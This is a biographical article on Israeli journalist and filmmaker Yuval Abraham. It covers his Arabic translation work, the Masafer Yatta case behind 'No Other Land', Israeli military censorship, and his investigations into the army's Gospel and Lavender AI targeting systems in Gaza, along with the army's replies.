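# Yuval Abraham: Israeli journalist and filmmaker at Local Call and +972 Magazine

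## Arabic, translation and first reporting, to October 2023

Yuval Abraham, born in Beersheba in 1995, is an Israeli investigative reporter, documentary director and translator from Arabic into Hebrew. His wartime reports for the Hebrew news site Local Call and its English-language sister publication, +972 Magazine, revealed how the Israeli army used its Gospel and Lavender targeting systems in Gaza. He also co-directed *No Other Land*, which won an Academy Award in 2025, and *NAZA*, which won the Special Jury Prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026.

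Abraham traces all of this work to learning Arabic. He told the interviewer David Remnick, in WNYC Studios' *No Other Land*, that he grew up in a mainstream Israeli town, met no Palestinians there and knew little about the West Bank. His grandfather, a Jew born in Jerusalem to a family from Yemen, spoke fluent Palestinian Arabic. Once Abraham could speak it too, he began visiting the West Bank and staying with families while the army demolished their homes, and he came to oppose the occupation. Ahmed Alnaouq (2022), a journalist from Gaza, recalls in *Across the wall* that Abraham answered "I learned Arabic" when Alnaouq asked him in 2019 why his politics were so far from those of most Israelis.

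The army wanted to use Abraham's Arabic. Most Jewish Israelis must do military service, and at 19 he was assigned to the Intelligence Corps. He described what followed in a January 2019 essay for Local Call. Its title called Arabic a new identity that Israel's nation-state law threatened to uproot. A week into the training course, he understood what the job would involve and decided to leave the army. He wrote that he did so partly for political reasons, because he did not want to use Arabic as a weapon, and partly for family reasons. While his release was being processed, the army made him a quartermaster in the Air Force. He left after a few weeks and volunteered for about two years in schools in Jaffa, Tel Aviv and Haifa. He then taught Arabic and translated from it.

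### Across the Wall

The largest of the translation projects was Across the Wall, a Facebook page that published Gazans' stories in Hebrew. It grew out of an interview Abraham did in 2019 for an article on how Palestinians in Gaza felt about Israel's elections. He messaged Alnaouq, whom he followed on Facebook but had never met. Alnaouq managed We Are Not Numbers, a project in which young Gazans write about their lives in English. Abraham described their call to *Haaretz* in November 2023, in an article that AURDIP, a French association of academics, republished. After about an hour, Alnaouq said he had never spoken to an Israeli before and started asking the questions himself. The two men found that they agreed on most things. Alnaouq wanted Israelis to read the stories, so Abraham appealed for translators on Facebook, and 150 people volunteered within an hour.

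The page opened in late 2019. At first the volunteers, who eventually numbered about 200, translated pieces that We Are Not Numbers had already published. The founders then had writers in Gaza write specifically for Israeli readers, and paired each writer with a Hebrew-speaking journalist who translated the text and explained how Israelis saw the subject. Some posts were about children fleeing bombardment, and others were about ordinary matters such as cleaning up a beach. Alnaouq wrote that all of the page's staff supported a one-state solution and had made it the project's central political vision.

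Few Israelis read the page in quiet months, but its audience grew during wars. Abraham, its founder, said more than a million people read its posts during the fighting of 2021, though his figure is weak evidence of how many readers the posts persuaded. He said most of the comments were harsh, and that the most common reply to a post about a bombed family was that Hamas was to blame. He also received messages from people who said the page had changed something in their view of the world. He thought others shared posts because a Gazan's words let them make a criticism they were afraid to make in their own name during a war.

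On 22 October 2023, two weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel and the start of the war in Gaza, a missile hit the building where Alnaouq's relatives had gathered for safety. Alnaouq was in London. The BBC's *The writers who reached out across the divide* reports 21 dead, most of them children; the page's announcement at the end of October gave the figure as 23 and said that posts would pause. Abraham closed the comments beneath the announcement, which the page had never done before. In the weeks that followed, Abraham told the BBC that he had made a commitment to Alnaouq and would not stop. Alnaouq, however, said that the project had failed, since its aim had been to prevent such wars, and that he did not know how he could now persuade other Palestinians to write for Israelis.

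### Local Call and +972 Magazine

By then Abraham's main work was reporting, and he was on the staff of Local Call. According to +972 Magazine's page about the site, Local Call is published by 972 Advancement of Citizen Journalism, the non-profit that also publishes +972, and Just Vision, a Washington-based organisation that makes documentary films about Israelis and Palestinians. Just Vision's *Yuval Abraham* lists him as a member of its team. Local Call's stated commitments include equality, freedom of information and "resisting the occupation".

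Palestinian and Israeli journalists together run +972, which is named after the telephone code that covers Israel and the Palestinian territories. The non-profit behind +972 and Local Call had a budget of around $1.8 million and over two dozen staff in 2024, according to the Reuters Institute's *As Israeli mainstream TV ignores Gazans’ suffering*. Readers gave $1.2 million of that, and the outlets also take institutional grants. The magazine alone had only six full-time staff in 2025, and Abraham worked between the two newsrooms, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *+972 and Local Call*.

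Several writers publish on both sites, which sometimes translate each other's stories. The magazine's report on censorship in 2024 carries a note that a version first appeared in Hebrew on Local Call. Ghousoon Bisharat, the editor-in-chief of +972, told GIJN that Palestinian journalists and editors had taken part in all of the wartime investigations, and that this affected how the outlets framed them. Investigations published under Abraham's name have therefore usually involved several people, both Israeli and Palestinian.

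Local Call and +972 Magazine have a limited audience inside Israel. Almost half of Israelis get their news from television, and Michael Hauser Tov, *Haaretz*'s chief political correspondent, told the Reuters Institute that independent outlets are not very important in the Israeli media landscape. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, conceded that the two sites might have little direct influence on Israeli opinion. He argued that they had influence abroad because major foreign outlets cited their investigations, and that this could indirectly restrain Israel.

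Abraham said in late 2021 that these were "the only places" where he could try to expose what he called the mechanisms of oppression in Israel. His examples were documenting the demolition of a Palestinian family's home in Jerusalem and speaking to refugees in Jenin. He was also reporting from Masafer Yatta, a group of villages in the southern West Bank, where he had met the Palestinian activist and journalist Basel Adra.

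One investigation from that autumn is closer to his later work, because it began with a secret intelligence document. In October 2021 Israel's defence ministry declared six Palestinian civil society groups, including the human rights group Al-Haq, to be terrorist organisations. It accused them of serving the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, a faction with an armed wing. In November Abraham, Rapoport and their colleague Oren Ziv reported on a dossier that the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, had prepared for European governments to support the accusation. They found that it relied heavily on the interrogation of two accountants whom a different organisation had dismissed, and that it contained no direct proof against the six. Israeli officials maintained that they had stronger evidence which they could not publish. But in July 2022 nine European governments said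 they had received no substantial information that would justify changing their policy, and that they would keep working with the groups. Israel kept the designations in force.

### The military censor

The two outlets must submit anything they want to print about security to the military censor, a unit of the army's Military Intelligence Directorate. In *Under the radar, Israel steps up censorship and suppression of independent reporting* (2025), the Committee to Protect Journalists calls the office a legacy of British colonialism. The requirement comes from emergency regulations that Israel adopted after its founding and has never repealed.

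Editors first decide for themselves which articles touch on "security issues". The censor's definition of that phrase fills six pages and includes arms deals, prisoners in administrative detention and parts of foreign policy, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli military censor bans highest number of articles in over a decade*. The censor can then approve an article, cut parts of it or ban it entirely, and can also order changes to published articles. A 1989 High Court ruling allows the censor to intervene only when publication is nearly certain to cause real damage to state security.

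Outlets are not allowed to tell readers that the censor has cut something, so readers can see only the gaps. Columbia Journalism Review gives an example from August 2025, after Israel had been at war with Iran. The Israeli site Walla reported that the prime minister's office at the army's Tel Aviv headquarters had become unusable and needed renovation, but did not mention what had damaged it. The censor can fine or close an outlet and bring criminal charges, although +972 knew of no case in recent years where it had done so.

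The known figures come from requests to the censor by +972 and the Movement for Freedom of Information, an Israeli group. +972 Magazine's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship* gives the figures for 2024. A June 2026 article by Haggai Matar, the magazine's executive director, gives those for 2025 and is available in French as Université populaire de Toulouse's *15 articles par jour*.

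| Year | Articles submitted | Barred outright | Cut in part | Share barred or cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10,527 | 613 | 2,703 | 31.5% |
| 2024 | 20,770 | 1,635 | 6,265 | 38.0% |
| 2025 | 17,176 | 753 | 4,974 | 33.3% |

In 2020, a quiet year, the censor barred 116 articles and cut parts of 1,403, according to +972 Magazine. The 613 bans in 2023 were the most since the magazine began collecting figures in 2011, and the 2024 total was more than double that. Editors submitted more articles during the war, which explains part of the rise but not all of it, because the share that the censor barred or cut also grew. In 2025 outright bans fell by more than half and partial cuts by about a fifth, but both stayed far above their 2011 to 2023 averages of roughly 320 bans and 2,300 cuts a year.

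These totals are a rough measure, because a partial cut counts the same whether it removes one name or the main finding of an investigation. The censor is exempt from Israel's freedom of information law. It supplies the totals voluntarily but refuses to break them down by outlet or reason, so they do not show how much of Local Call's reporting it has stopped. The totals also exclude stories that reporters never attempt. Rapoport told GIJN that this was the larger problem, and that his newsroom avoids many subjects because it knows the censor would block them.

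He gave one example of how the limits can shift. In January 2024 Local Call wanted to report that the army was using bunker-buster bombs, whose explosions release lethal gas, to kill militants in Gaza's tunnels. The censor made this difficult, and the first version left out some of what the reporters knew. After it emerged that the gas had also suffocated Israeli hostages and other media took up the subject, the censor let the site publish a much more detailed account. The Intercept (2023) obtained an order that the censor had sent to the media early in the war, which listed weapons and hostages among eight forbidden subjects.

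Censorship explains only part of what Israelis fail to see. +972 Magazine pointed out in its report on the 2023 figures that the rules do not stop newspapers or television channels from describing what the war has done to civilians in Gaza, or from using the work of Palestinian reporters there. Matar puts it more sharply in the Université populaire de Toulouse translation, saying that Israeli journalists remain largely free to cover what they think important and that most choose not to cover this. Their audience seems content with that choice. In a poll by the Hebrew University's aChord Center, cited by the Reuters Institute, 64% of Israelis said that domestic coverage of Gaza was balanced and did not need to report more widely on Palestinian suffering.

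## No Other Land, 2019 to 2025

*No Other Land* documents the demolition of homes in Masafer Yatta between 2019 and 2023, and the friendship between Abraham and Basel Adra, who grew up there. The army claimed the land as a training ground before either man was born.

### The firing zone

About 1,200 Palestinians live in 13 communities in Masafer Yatta, in the hills south of Hebron, according to UN figures in Xinhua's *UN warns of fresh displacement in West Bank's Masafer Yatta* (2026). Most families farm and keep sheep and goats, and many live in or beside caves that earlier generations dug. Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli army veterans who support the residents, gives a chronology of the case in *The 12 Villages of Masafer Yatta* (2026). The army closed part of the area for training in 1980 and another part in 1982. It later joined the two as Firing Zone 918, which covers about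 30 square kilometres. In November 1999 soldiers removed more than 700 people and destroyed homes and cisterns. The residents petitioned Israel's Supreme Court, which let them return in 2000 until it reached a decision, 22 years later.

Much of the case depended on who was living there in 1980, because military law forbids the army to evict permanent residents from a closed zone. Adra and Abraham set out the residents' evidence in a July 2023 feature for The Nation, *The Destruction of This Palestinian Community Was Green-Lighted by Israel’s Supreme Court*. British surveyors put the villages' names on a map in 1879, and aerial photographs from 1945 show the villages. Israel's records show that its army blew up 15 stone structures in the village of Jinba in 1966, when Jordan ruled the area, and later compensated the residents.

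The residents also argued that the army had no right to evict them even if some families had lived there only part of the year. The Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits an occupying power from forcibly transferring the people under its control. They denied that the zone's real purpose was training. At a secret meeting in July 1981, Ariel Sharon, then agriculture minister, offered the army land there and said Israel had an interest in the army's presence because Arab villagers were spreading towards the desert. He said this a year after the first closure, so his words are most relevant to the zone's extension in 1982.

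The state replied that the army needed the ground, that Palestinians had used it only seasonally in 1980, and that the petitioners had not proved they owned it. It accused them of building permanent structures in defiance of the closure and court orders, and of refusing every compromise. Under its 2012 offer, four of the twelve villages in the zone could stay. People from the others would lose their homes but could work their land on weekends and Jewish holidays, and for two 30-day periods a year. In 2018 the state proposed emptying several villages for fifteen weeks in a six-month period. The residents rejected both offers because each required people to leave their homes.

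On 4 May 2022 three judges rejected the petition. Justice David Mintz, who wrote the ruling, concluded from aerial photographs that nobody had lived there permanently before 1980. He held that the stone houses of 1966 had no bearing on the situation 14 years later. He also held that the residents came to court with "unclean hands" because they had kept building, and that the Geneva Convention's ban on transfers did not apply.

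The judges also drew on a 1985 book by Yaacov Havakook, an Israeli anthropologist who had spent three years studying the area's herders. Both sides had cited it, according to Dawn's *Largest Palestinian displacement in decades looms after Israeli court ruling*. Havakook told Adra and Abraham that he had not known the state was using his research to justify an expulsion. He said that the families returned to the same caves every year and that everyone around knew the villages were theirs.

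In *Wrong to the Core* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Eliav Lieblich argued that the judges had asked the wrong question. An occupier may use land for the benefit of the local population or for operational military needs, and in his view general training serves neither purpose. He also objected to the finding of unclean hands, because Israel almost never lets Palestinians build legally in this part of the West Bank. The Israeli planning group Bimkom found that the army refused more than 99% of permit requests there between 2000 and 2020.

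The ruling allowed the army to evict about 1,000 people but did not order it to. Lynn Hastings, the UN's humanitarian coordinator, warned in *Court ruling on Masafer Yatta* that the residents had no legal remedy left in Israel. A week after the ruling, soldiers demolished the homes of nine families, leaving 45 people homeless.

### Four directors

From the age of five, Adra went with his mother to demonstrations against the expulsion, and by 2023 he had been filming demolitions for a decade. Abraham and Rachel Szor, an Israeli cinematographer, came to Masafer Yatta to report. It is half an hour's drive from Abraham's home town, Beersheba. Adra told *Variety* that the three became friends and activists together before they had the idea of a film. The fourth director, Hamdan Ballal, is a Palestinian from the nearby village of Susiya.

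None of the four had directed a documentary before. They share the credit for directing, writing and editing, and Szor was also the cinematographer. Two Norwegian producers, Fabien Greenberg and Bård Kjøge Rønning, produced the film.

The older footage came from Adra's family and neighbours, who had been filming for about 20 years. The directors added their own footage from 2019 to October 2023, including Szor's scenes of Adra and Abraham together. Soldiers entered Adra's house twice during those years and took computers and cameras.

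From one demolition, the film turns to Harun Abu Aram, a resident whom a soldier shot in a struggle over a generator, paralysing him from the neck down. He lived in a cave because his family had lost its house, and he eventually died of his injuries. The film ends just after 7 October 2023, with a settler shooting Adra's unarmed cousin, Zakaria. The settler said he acted in self-defence, and the police did not charge him.

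Between these events, the film returns to the two men and what each is free to do. Abraham, unlike Adra, can drive in and out of the West Bank. Abraham writes articles about the demolitions and is frustrated that they change so little. Adra tells him he wants results too quickly and needs to be patient. Adra has doubts too, and wonders aloud what people will do after seeing the footage.

### Berlin, February 2024

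The film premiered at the Berlin film festival on 16 February 2024, while Abraham was publishing investigations into the army's use of AI in Gaza. It won the festival's documentary prize and the audience award for documentaries in the Panorama section.

When he accepted the documentary prize, Abraham said that he and Adra were the same age and would go home in two days to a land where they were not equal. They lived 30 minutes apart, but Abraham was under civilian law and could vote and travel freely, while Adra was under military law and could do neither. Abraham called this "apartheid" and said it had to end. He also called for a ceasefire in Gaza, and Adra asked Germany to stop sending weapons to Israel.

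Israeli media and Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, called the ceremony antisemitic. Claudia Roth, the federal culture minister, called the two speeches "shockingly one-sided", and Berlin's culture senator, Joe Chialo, called them anti-Israeli propaganda. The festival's organisers replied that the filmmakers spoke for themselves and that people should accept their statements as long as they were lawful.

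One of Abraham's grandfathers lost most of his family in the Holocaust, and one of his grandmothers was born in an Italian concentration camp in Libya. Abraham told *The Guardian* that it was outrageous to call him antisemitic, on German soil, for demanding a ceasefire. He wrote on social media that people were misusing the word to silence Palestinians and Israelis like him, and that this "empties the word antisemitism of meaning" and so endangers Jews.

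By then he had received death threats and cancelled his flight home. A right-wing mob had gone to his family's house in Israel looking for him, and his relatives had left. The Committee to Protect Journalists urged the authorities to protect them. Abraham said he also feared for Adra, who had gone back to live under military rule among hostile settlements.

He later accepted one criticism from Israelis, that he had not mentioned the hostages Hamas was holding in Gaza. "In retrospect, I would have mentioned the hostages", he said on Israeli television. He explained that the speech was short and unplanned because the directors had not expected to win, and that a ceasefire would have helped the hostages too. He said the hardest thing for him was that his mother had suffered because of his words.

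### An Oscar without a distributor

Distributors in 24 countries took the film, but none in the United States did. Some commentators called this soft censorship. The evidence for a political motive is circumstantial, but poor reviews cannot explain the lack of a US distributor, since all 105 reviews counted by Rotten Tomatoes were positive. The filmmakers arranged American screenings through a booking company instead. A week at Lincoln Center in New York in November 2024 qualified the film for the Academy Awards, and a small cinema release followed early in 2025.

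On 2 March 2025, *No Other Land* won the Academy Award for best documentary feature. Abraham said in his speech that the destruction of Gaza must end and, this time, that the hostages must be freed. He again contrasted his legal position with Adra's. He called for a political solution with national rights for both peoples and said US foreign policy was helping to block it.

Israel's culture minister, Miki Zohar, called the award a sad moment for cinema. He said that turning the defamation of Israel into a means of international promotion was "sabotage against the State of Israel", especially after the Hamas attack. Roni Aboulafia of the Israeli Documentary Filmmakers Forum called Zohar's remarks shameful and a sign of growing limits on free speech. The mayor of Miami Beach, Florida, tried to stop a local screening, then backed down. In 2026 Zohar threatened to have Abraham's citizenship revoked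 over *NAZA*.

Some critics disputed the film's account of the land. In *TheWrap*, Golan Ramraz called it propaganda in the form of journalism, objecting that there was little settlement in the area in the 1980s and that Israel had offered compromises. His first claim matches the Supreme Court's finding but contradicts the evidence of the maps and of the houses in Jinba. Israel did offer compromises, but they would still have put people out of their homes for part or all of the year. The filmmakers describe the film as an act of resistance and do not present themselves as neutral.

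The film's American audience grew after the prize. In April 2025 the filmmakers offered it for rent online in North America for three weeks, with the proceeds going to Masafer Yatta. It reached American streaming platforms that October. The filmmakers said they had turned down an earlier deal with the streaming company Mubi because the venture capital firm Sequoia had invested in Mubi.

### The boycott campaign's objection

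The Palestinian Campaign for the Academic and Cultural Boycott of Israel (PACBI) also objected to the film, saying it broke the campaign's guidelines against "normalisation", meaning joint projects that make relations between Israelis and Palestinians look ordinary while the occupation continues. It argued that Palestinians did not need Israelis to validate their history or give them permission to tell it.

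People in the villages responded to the campaign in +972 Magazine. Nidal Younis, the head of the Masafer Yatta village council, said he respected the campaign's criticism but that the film did more good than harm and nobody should boycott it. He said it told a Palestinian story and no Israeli one, and he called Abraham "a true partner". Jihad Al-Nawaja, who heads the council in Susiya, called Abraham "far more Palestinian" than most of the people attacking him online. Their support does not resolve PACBI's complaint that foreign audiences listen more readily when an Israeli stands beside the Palestinian. But both men speak for communities the film is about, and both valued the Israeli and foreign activists who stay in the villages when settlers or soldiers come.

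### The villages after the award

Three weeks after the Oscar ceremony, on the evening of 24 March 2025, masked settlers attacked Susiya as residents were about to break the Ramadan fast. Nasser Nawajah, a resident, described the settlers smashing cars and attacking houses and people in NPR's *Hamdan Ballal, a Palestinian director beaten by Israeli settlers, is now released* (2025). Ballal's lawyer said settlers had punched and kicked him. Soldiers took Ballal, who had head injuries, from an ambulance and held him until the next day.

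The army gave a different account. It said that "terrorists" had started the violence by throwing rocks at Israelis' vehicles, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Oscar-winning Palestinian director Hamdan Ballal freed by Israel, friend says* (2025). It told NPR that it had detained an Israeli civilian, as well as three Palestinians on suspicion of throwing rocks at its forces. Witnesses denied that Ballal had thrown anything. Foreign activists filmed masked settlers breaking the windows of their car in the same area at about the same time. Their video supports the residents' account, though it does not establish what happened to Ballal. More than 800 members of the Academy signed a letter criticising the Academy for failing to support him publicly.

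In July 2025 a settler shot dead Awdah Hathaleen, who had worked as a consultant on the film. The European Union and the United States had previously sanctioned the settler.

Demolitions and attacks continued in the summer of 2026. On 4 August the Israeli authorities partly demolished a school in Masafer Yatta, according to the UN humanitarian office's *Humanitarian Situation Report 28 August 2026*. *How settler violence and settlement expansion are impacting life across the West Bank*, published by Arab News the same month, described the hamlet of Khirbet al-Tuba after a settler attack that left three homes burnt out and its solar panels smashed.

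In September the army began to demolish whole communities. Adra (2026) reported in *‘Everything necessary for human life was erased’* that on 2 September bulldozers flattened all 12 family homes in Al-Taban, along with its animal pens and water tanks. He wrote that this left about 70 people homeless, while the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights' *Israeli Occupation Forces Demolish 38 Structures in Masafer Yatta* (2026) counted 58. The villagers had submitted a building plan in 2020, but the authorities rejected it about two months before the demolition because the military commander responsible for planning had not approved it. One resident, Suad Abu Obeid, told Adra the soldiers had promised to come back every week and destroy another village.

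Six days later the bulldozers came back, this time to northern Fakhit, on the opposite hill. The UN counted nearly 60 people displaced that day, Xinhua reported. On 23 September the bulldozers reached Jinba, the village whose stone houses had featured in the court case. About 180 of its roughly 300 people lost their homes, according to IsraelInfo's *Масштабный снос в Масафер-Ятта*. In three weeks the demolitions made about 300 people homeless, a quarter of the population of Masafer Yatta.

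Adra and Abraham wrote in The Nation in 2023 that Israel was already removing the residents house by house, which hurt its image less than a mass expulsion would, but they thought a mass expulsion was also very likely. By September 2026, Israel was destroying most of a village in a day. Smaller demolitions continued that autumn. In late November, WAFA's *Israeli forces demolish residential room, cave and agricultural structures in Masafer Yatta* (2026) reported that Israeli forces had demolished another home and one of the caves.

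## Reporting on the Gospel and Lavender, 2023 and 2024

The war in Gaza began four months before *No Other Land* opened in Berlin. During those months, Abraham asked Israeli intelligence officers what the army now allowed itself to bomb and how many civilians it was prepared to kill in doing so. The army was striking far more targets a day than in earlier wars, and his reporting turned to artificial intelligence because the army's software helped explain how it produced so many.

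### Two kinds of source

At a journalism festival in Perugia in April 2025, Abraham divided his sources into two groups, according to GIJN. The first group is whistleblowers. Some, horrified by the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, joined or rejoined military intelligence but soon felt they were taking part in atrocities. They want other Israelis to know. People in the second group see nothing wrong with what they did and talk about it openly. Abraham telephones them, and he thinks it helps that he is curious and unthreatening and has a good Israeli accent.

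The articles quote both officers who objected to the practices and officers who approved of them. One officer agreed to an interview because the air force had bombed a house with two other families inside, hours after the target had left. Another told Abraham that it was not worth an officer's time to verify every junior militant in wartime, and that he could live with the mistakes. Testimony like his is in one way stronger evidence, because someone who approves of a practice has little motive to invent it. But neither group is a representative sample of the officers involved, and the articles identify them by an initial at most.

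Abraham also said that even the more critical Israeli outlets tend to report on individual soldiers' actions. He and his colleagues look at the rules commanders set and pass down, and he considers those rules the deadliest part of the war for Palestinians in Gaza. Abraham won the Emil Grunzweig award, an Israeli human rights prize, in 2024. In April 2025, the Nieman Fellows at Harvard gave +972 Magazine their Louis M. Lyons Award for its war coverage.

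### Power targets and the Gospel

The first of the two main investigations, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, came out on 30 November 2023. It drew on Abraham's interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, as well as Palestinian testimony and the army's statements. Several of the seven had worked on earlier wars in Gaza and knew the rules used then at first hand, but some of them were less certain about the new rules.

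The sources described four categories of target. Tactical targets are ordinary military ones, such as rocket launchers, weapons stores and armed squads. Underground targets are mainly tunnels, some of which run beneath homes. "Power targets" are high-rises in city centres and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. The fourth category is the family homes of suspected militants.

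Three sources who had planned or carried out strikes on power targets in the past said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. One said officers looked for towers where they could attribute half a floor to Hamas, then used that as the excuse to bring down the building. According to the army's figures, it bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days and classed 1,329 of them, just under half, as power targets.

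That number is official, but the account of the motive comes from the sources. The army said the strikes had damaged Hamas headquarters and other assets inside residential buildings. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target, but also that the air force had hit entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner".

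The sources said that in earlier wars the army emptied such towers before striking them and expected to kill nobody. Abraham found at least two residential high-rises the air force had destroyed without warning in October 2023. Residents of one, the 12-storey Al-Taj building in Gaza City, said its collapse buried about 120 people. Abraham assumed these were power targets, but no source confirmed it.

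Before striking a private home, the army estimated how many civilians the strike was likely to kill. Five sources said that each target file lists this figure under the heading "collateral damage". (The Hebrew acronym for this, naza, later became the title of Abraham's second film.) Commanders then set a general limit. Under an order of "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could attack every target with a figure of five or fewer. One source who had worked on previous operations said that in those operations the army did not always approve strikes on homes with a figure of five, and that a senior Hamas commander had to be living there.

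The article cites the Gospel to explain how the air force was still finding more targets after nearly two months of this war. In 2014 and 2021, it had run out of targets of military value within weeks. The article's figures give the following rates.

| War in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
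| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The Gospel processes large amounts of surveillance data and recommends buildings and other structures to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told an Israeli news site earlier in 2023 that the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said its new machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. A source who worked in the army's targeting division said that officers had no time to look deeply into a target and that their superiors judged them by how many they generated. The article's title quotes a former intelligence officer, who said that a person still looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

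None of this shows how many of the 15,000 targets came from the Gospel, and Abraham wrote only that the answer "may lie" there. The army also linked the Gospel to its output, announcing on 2 November 2023 that the system allowed it to produce targets at a fast pace. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the army credited AI with helping it select many of its targets while reducing civilian casualties. In its reply to Abraham, the army did not discuss particular strikes but said that it attacked only military targets, gave warnings when circumstances allowed, and faced an enemy that used civilians as human shields. Abraham's sources also said that Hamas often deliberately endangered civilians.

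### How Lavender marked people

Four months later, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) described a second system, which marks people, whereas the Gospel marks buildings. Abraham's six sources were all intelligence officers who had served in the current war and had worked directly with AI-generated targets. +972 shared their accounts with *The Guardian*, which published them the same day, 3 April, in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024). The *Guardian* article reached a much larger audience, but it does not independently confirm the story because it relied on the same six people.

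The officers said the army needed the system because its policy had changed. Previously, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to gather evidence of the target's rank, find the address and find out when the target was there, which was manageable for a list of a few dozen people. After 7 October the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing this way, whatever their rank. The list grew to tens of thousands of people, many of whom Israeli intelligence had never tracked.

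Lavender was built to identify militants. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, to learn the characteristics they shared. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Abraham's sources did not list the characteristics. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a similar machine, and Abraham took examples from the book, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses.

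The army set the rating above which Lavender's ratings made a person a target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army lowered this threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and attacked people with lower ratings. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but B. said the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that broader definitions brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data had also included civil defence workers. He thought this made the system more likely to pick out civilians, because it had learned to treat their patterns of communication as suspicious.

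About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand. They judged that Lavender had correctly linked the person to Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then approved its general use. After that, the sources said, officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the system had chosen someone. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man, since the military wings have no women. This check could not detect when Lavender had marked a man in error. B. said this happened most often when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

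A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. This figure does not count strikes or deaths, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list and a strike on a home could kill many people who were never on it. The rate is also imprecise because it comes from a sample. If the sample had 400 names, chance alone would allow a true rate of about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. Whenever the army lowered the threshold, it added people who looked less like known militants, so the share of errors probably rose. Names in the sample were checked for a link to Hamas, which is a looser standard than membership of its military wing.

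### From the list to the family home

The next step was to find the marked person. Several automatic programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, tracked thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. The officers said the army attacked people there because homes were the easiest places to find them. In the first two weeks, officers entered several thousand names, including Hamas's special forces and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said they later added everyone Lavender had marked. Another source had once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because attacks had slowed.

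Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. Three sources said they had witnessed a case in which the air force bombed a home and the target was not there. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save the expensive ones. These bombs usually destroyed the whole house.

One source said that in the first weeks the army would accept killing up to 15 civilians for each junior militant, and another said up to 20. B. remembered the limit as 15 in the first week, then five, then higher again. The limits for senior commanders were far higher. B. said officers knew that a strike on 2 December 2023 against a battalion commander in Shuja'iya, in Gaza City, would kill more than 100 civilians. Abraham reported that the army approved about 300 civilian deaths to target Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's brigade in central Gaza. By comparison, an American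 general who had helped run the air war against Islamic State said in 2021 that the limit would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

The army predicted the deaths in a house by taking the number of people who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left. If half the neighbourhood had left, it counted five people in a house where ten had lived. Sources said that nobody checked who was inside, and that the army once bombed a house where several families had been hiding together.

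The six officers disagreed on how long this lasted. One, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. But the army approved the automatic use of Lavender only about two weeks into the war, and another source said its full list went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, the army may have bombed far fewer people from Lavender's list than the figure of 37,000 suggests. Abraham reported both accounts without settling the difference. By April 2024, his sources said, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes.

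### The army's reply

On the day the story came out, the army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one, and called its information systems "merely tools for analysts" (The Washington Times, 2024). It told Abraham that no list of people to kill existed and that an analyst had to examine every target independently.

In June 2024 the army published a longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which it last updated in October 2026. The statement describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. According to the army, being listed in the database is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst must identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the finding. An operational commander then decides whether to strike after weighing the civilian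 harm expected from that individual strike. The army says its procedures do not allow it to attack by category.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes Lavender as a decision-support system, software that recommends targets while people keep the power to approve them. The army and Abraham's sources can both accept that description. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible for the same reason, and says they differ over what analysts do after the software produces a name. The army's statement is mostly about what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did in the autumn of 2023. But the officers also said the army had authorised what they did, so the gap between rules and practice cannot explain the whole disagreement.

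### Testing the reporting

The figures for permitted civilian deaths have the best support. Kingsley and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records for the *New York Times* article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. They reported that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even against the lowest-ranking fighters. In previous wars the limit was sometimes five and rarely ten or more. The army acknowledged it had changed its rules after the attack but said it had always followed the law.

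The *Times* also confirmed the much higher limits for senior commanders. Four officers said that the army had occasionally approved strikes endangering more than 100 civilians, and three of them named the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari as a target of one. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian casualties, estimated that the strike on him killed at least 125 other people. The *Times* dates the changes more precisely than Abraham's sources did. On 5 November 2023 the army began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat to its troops.

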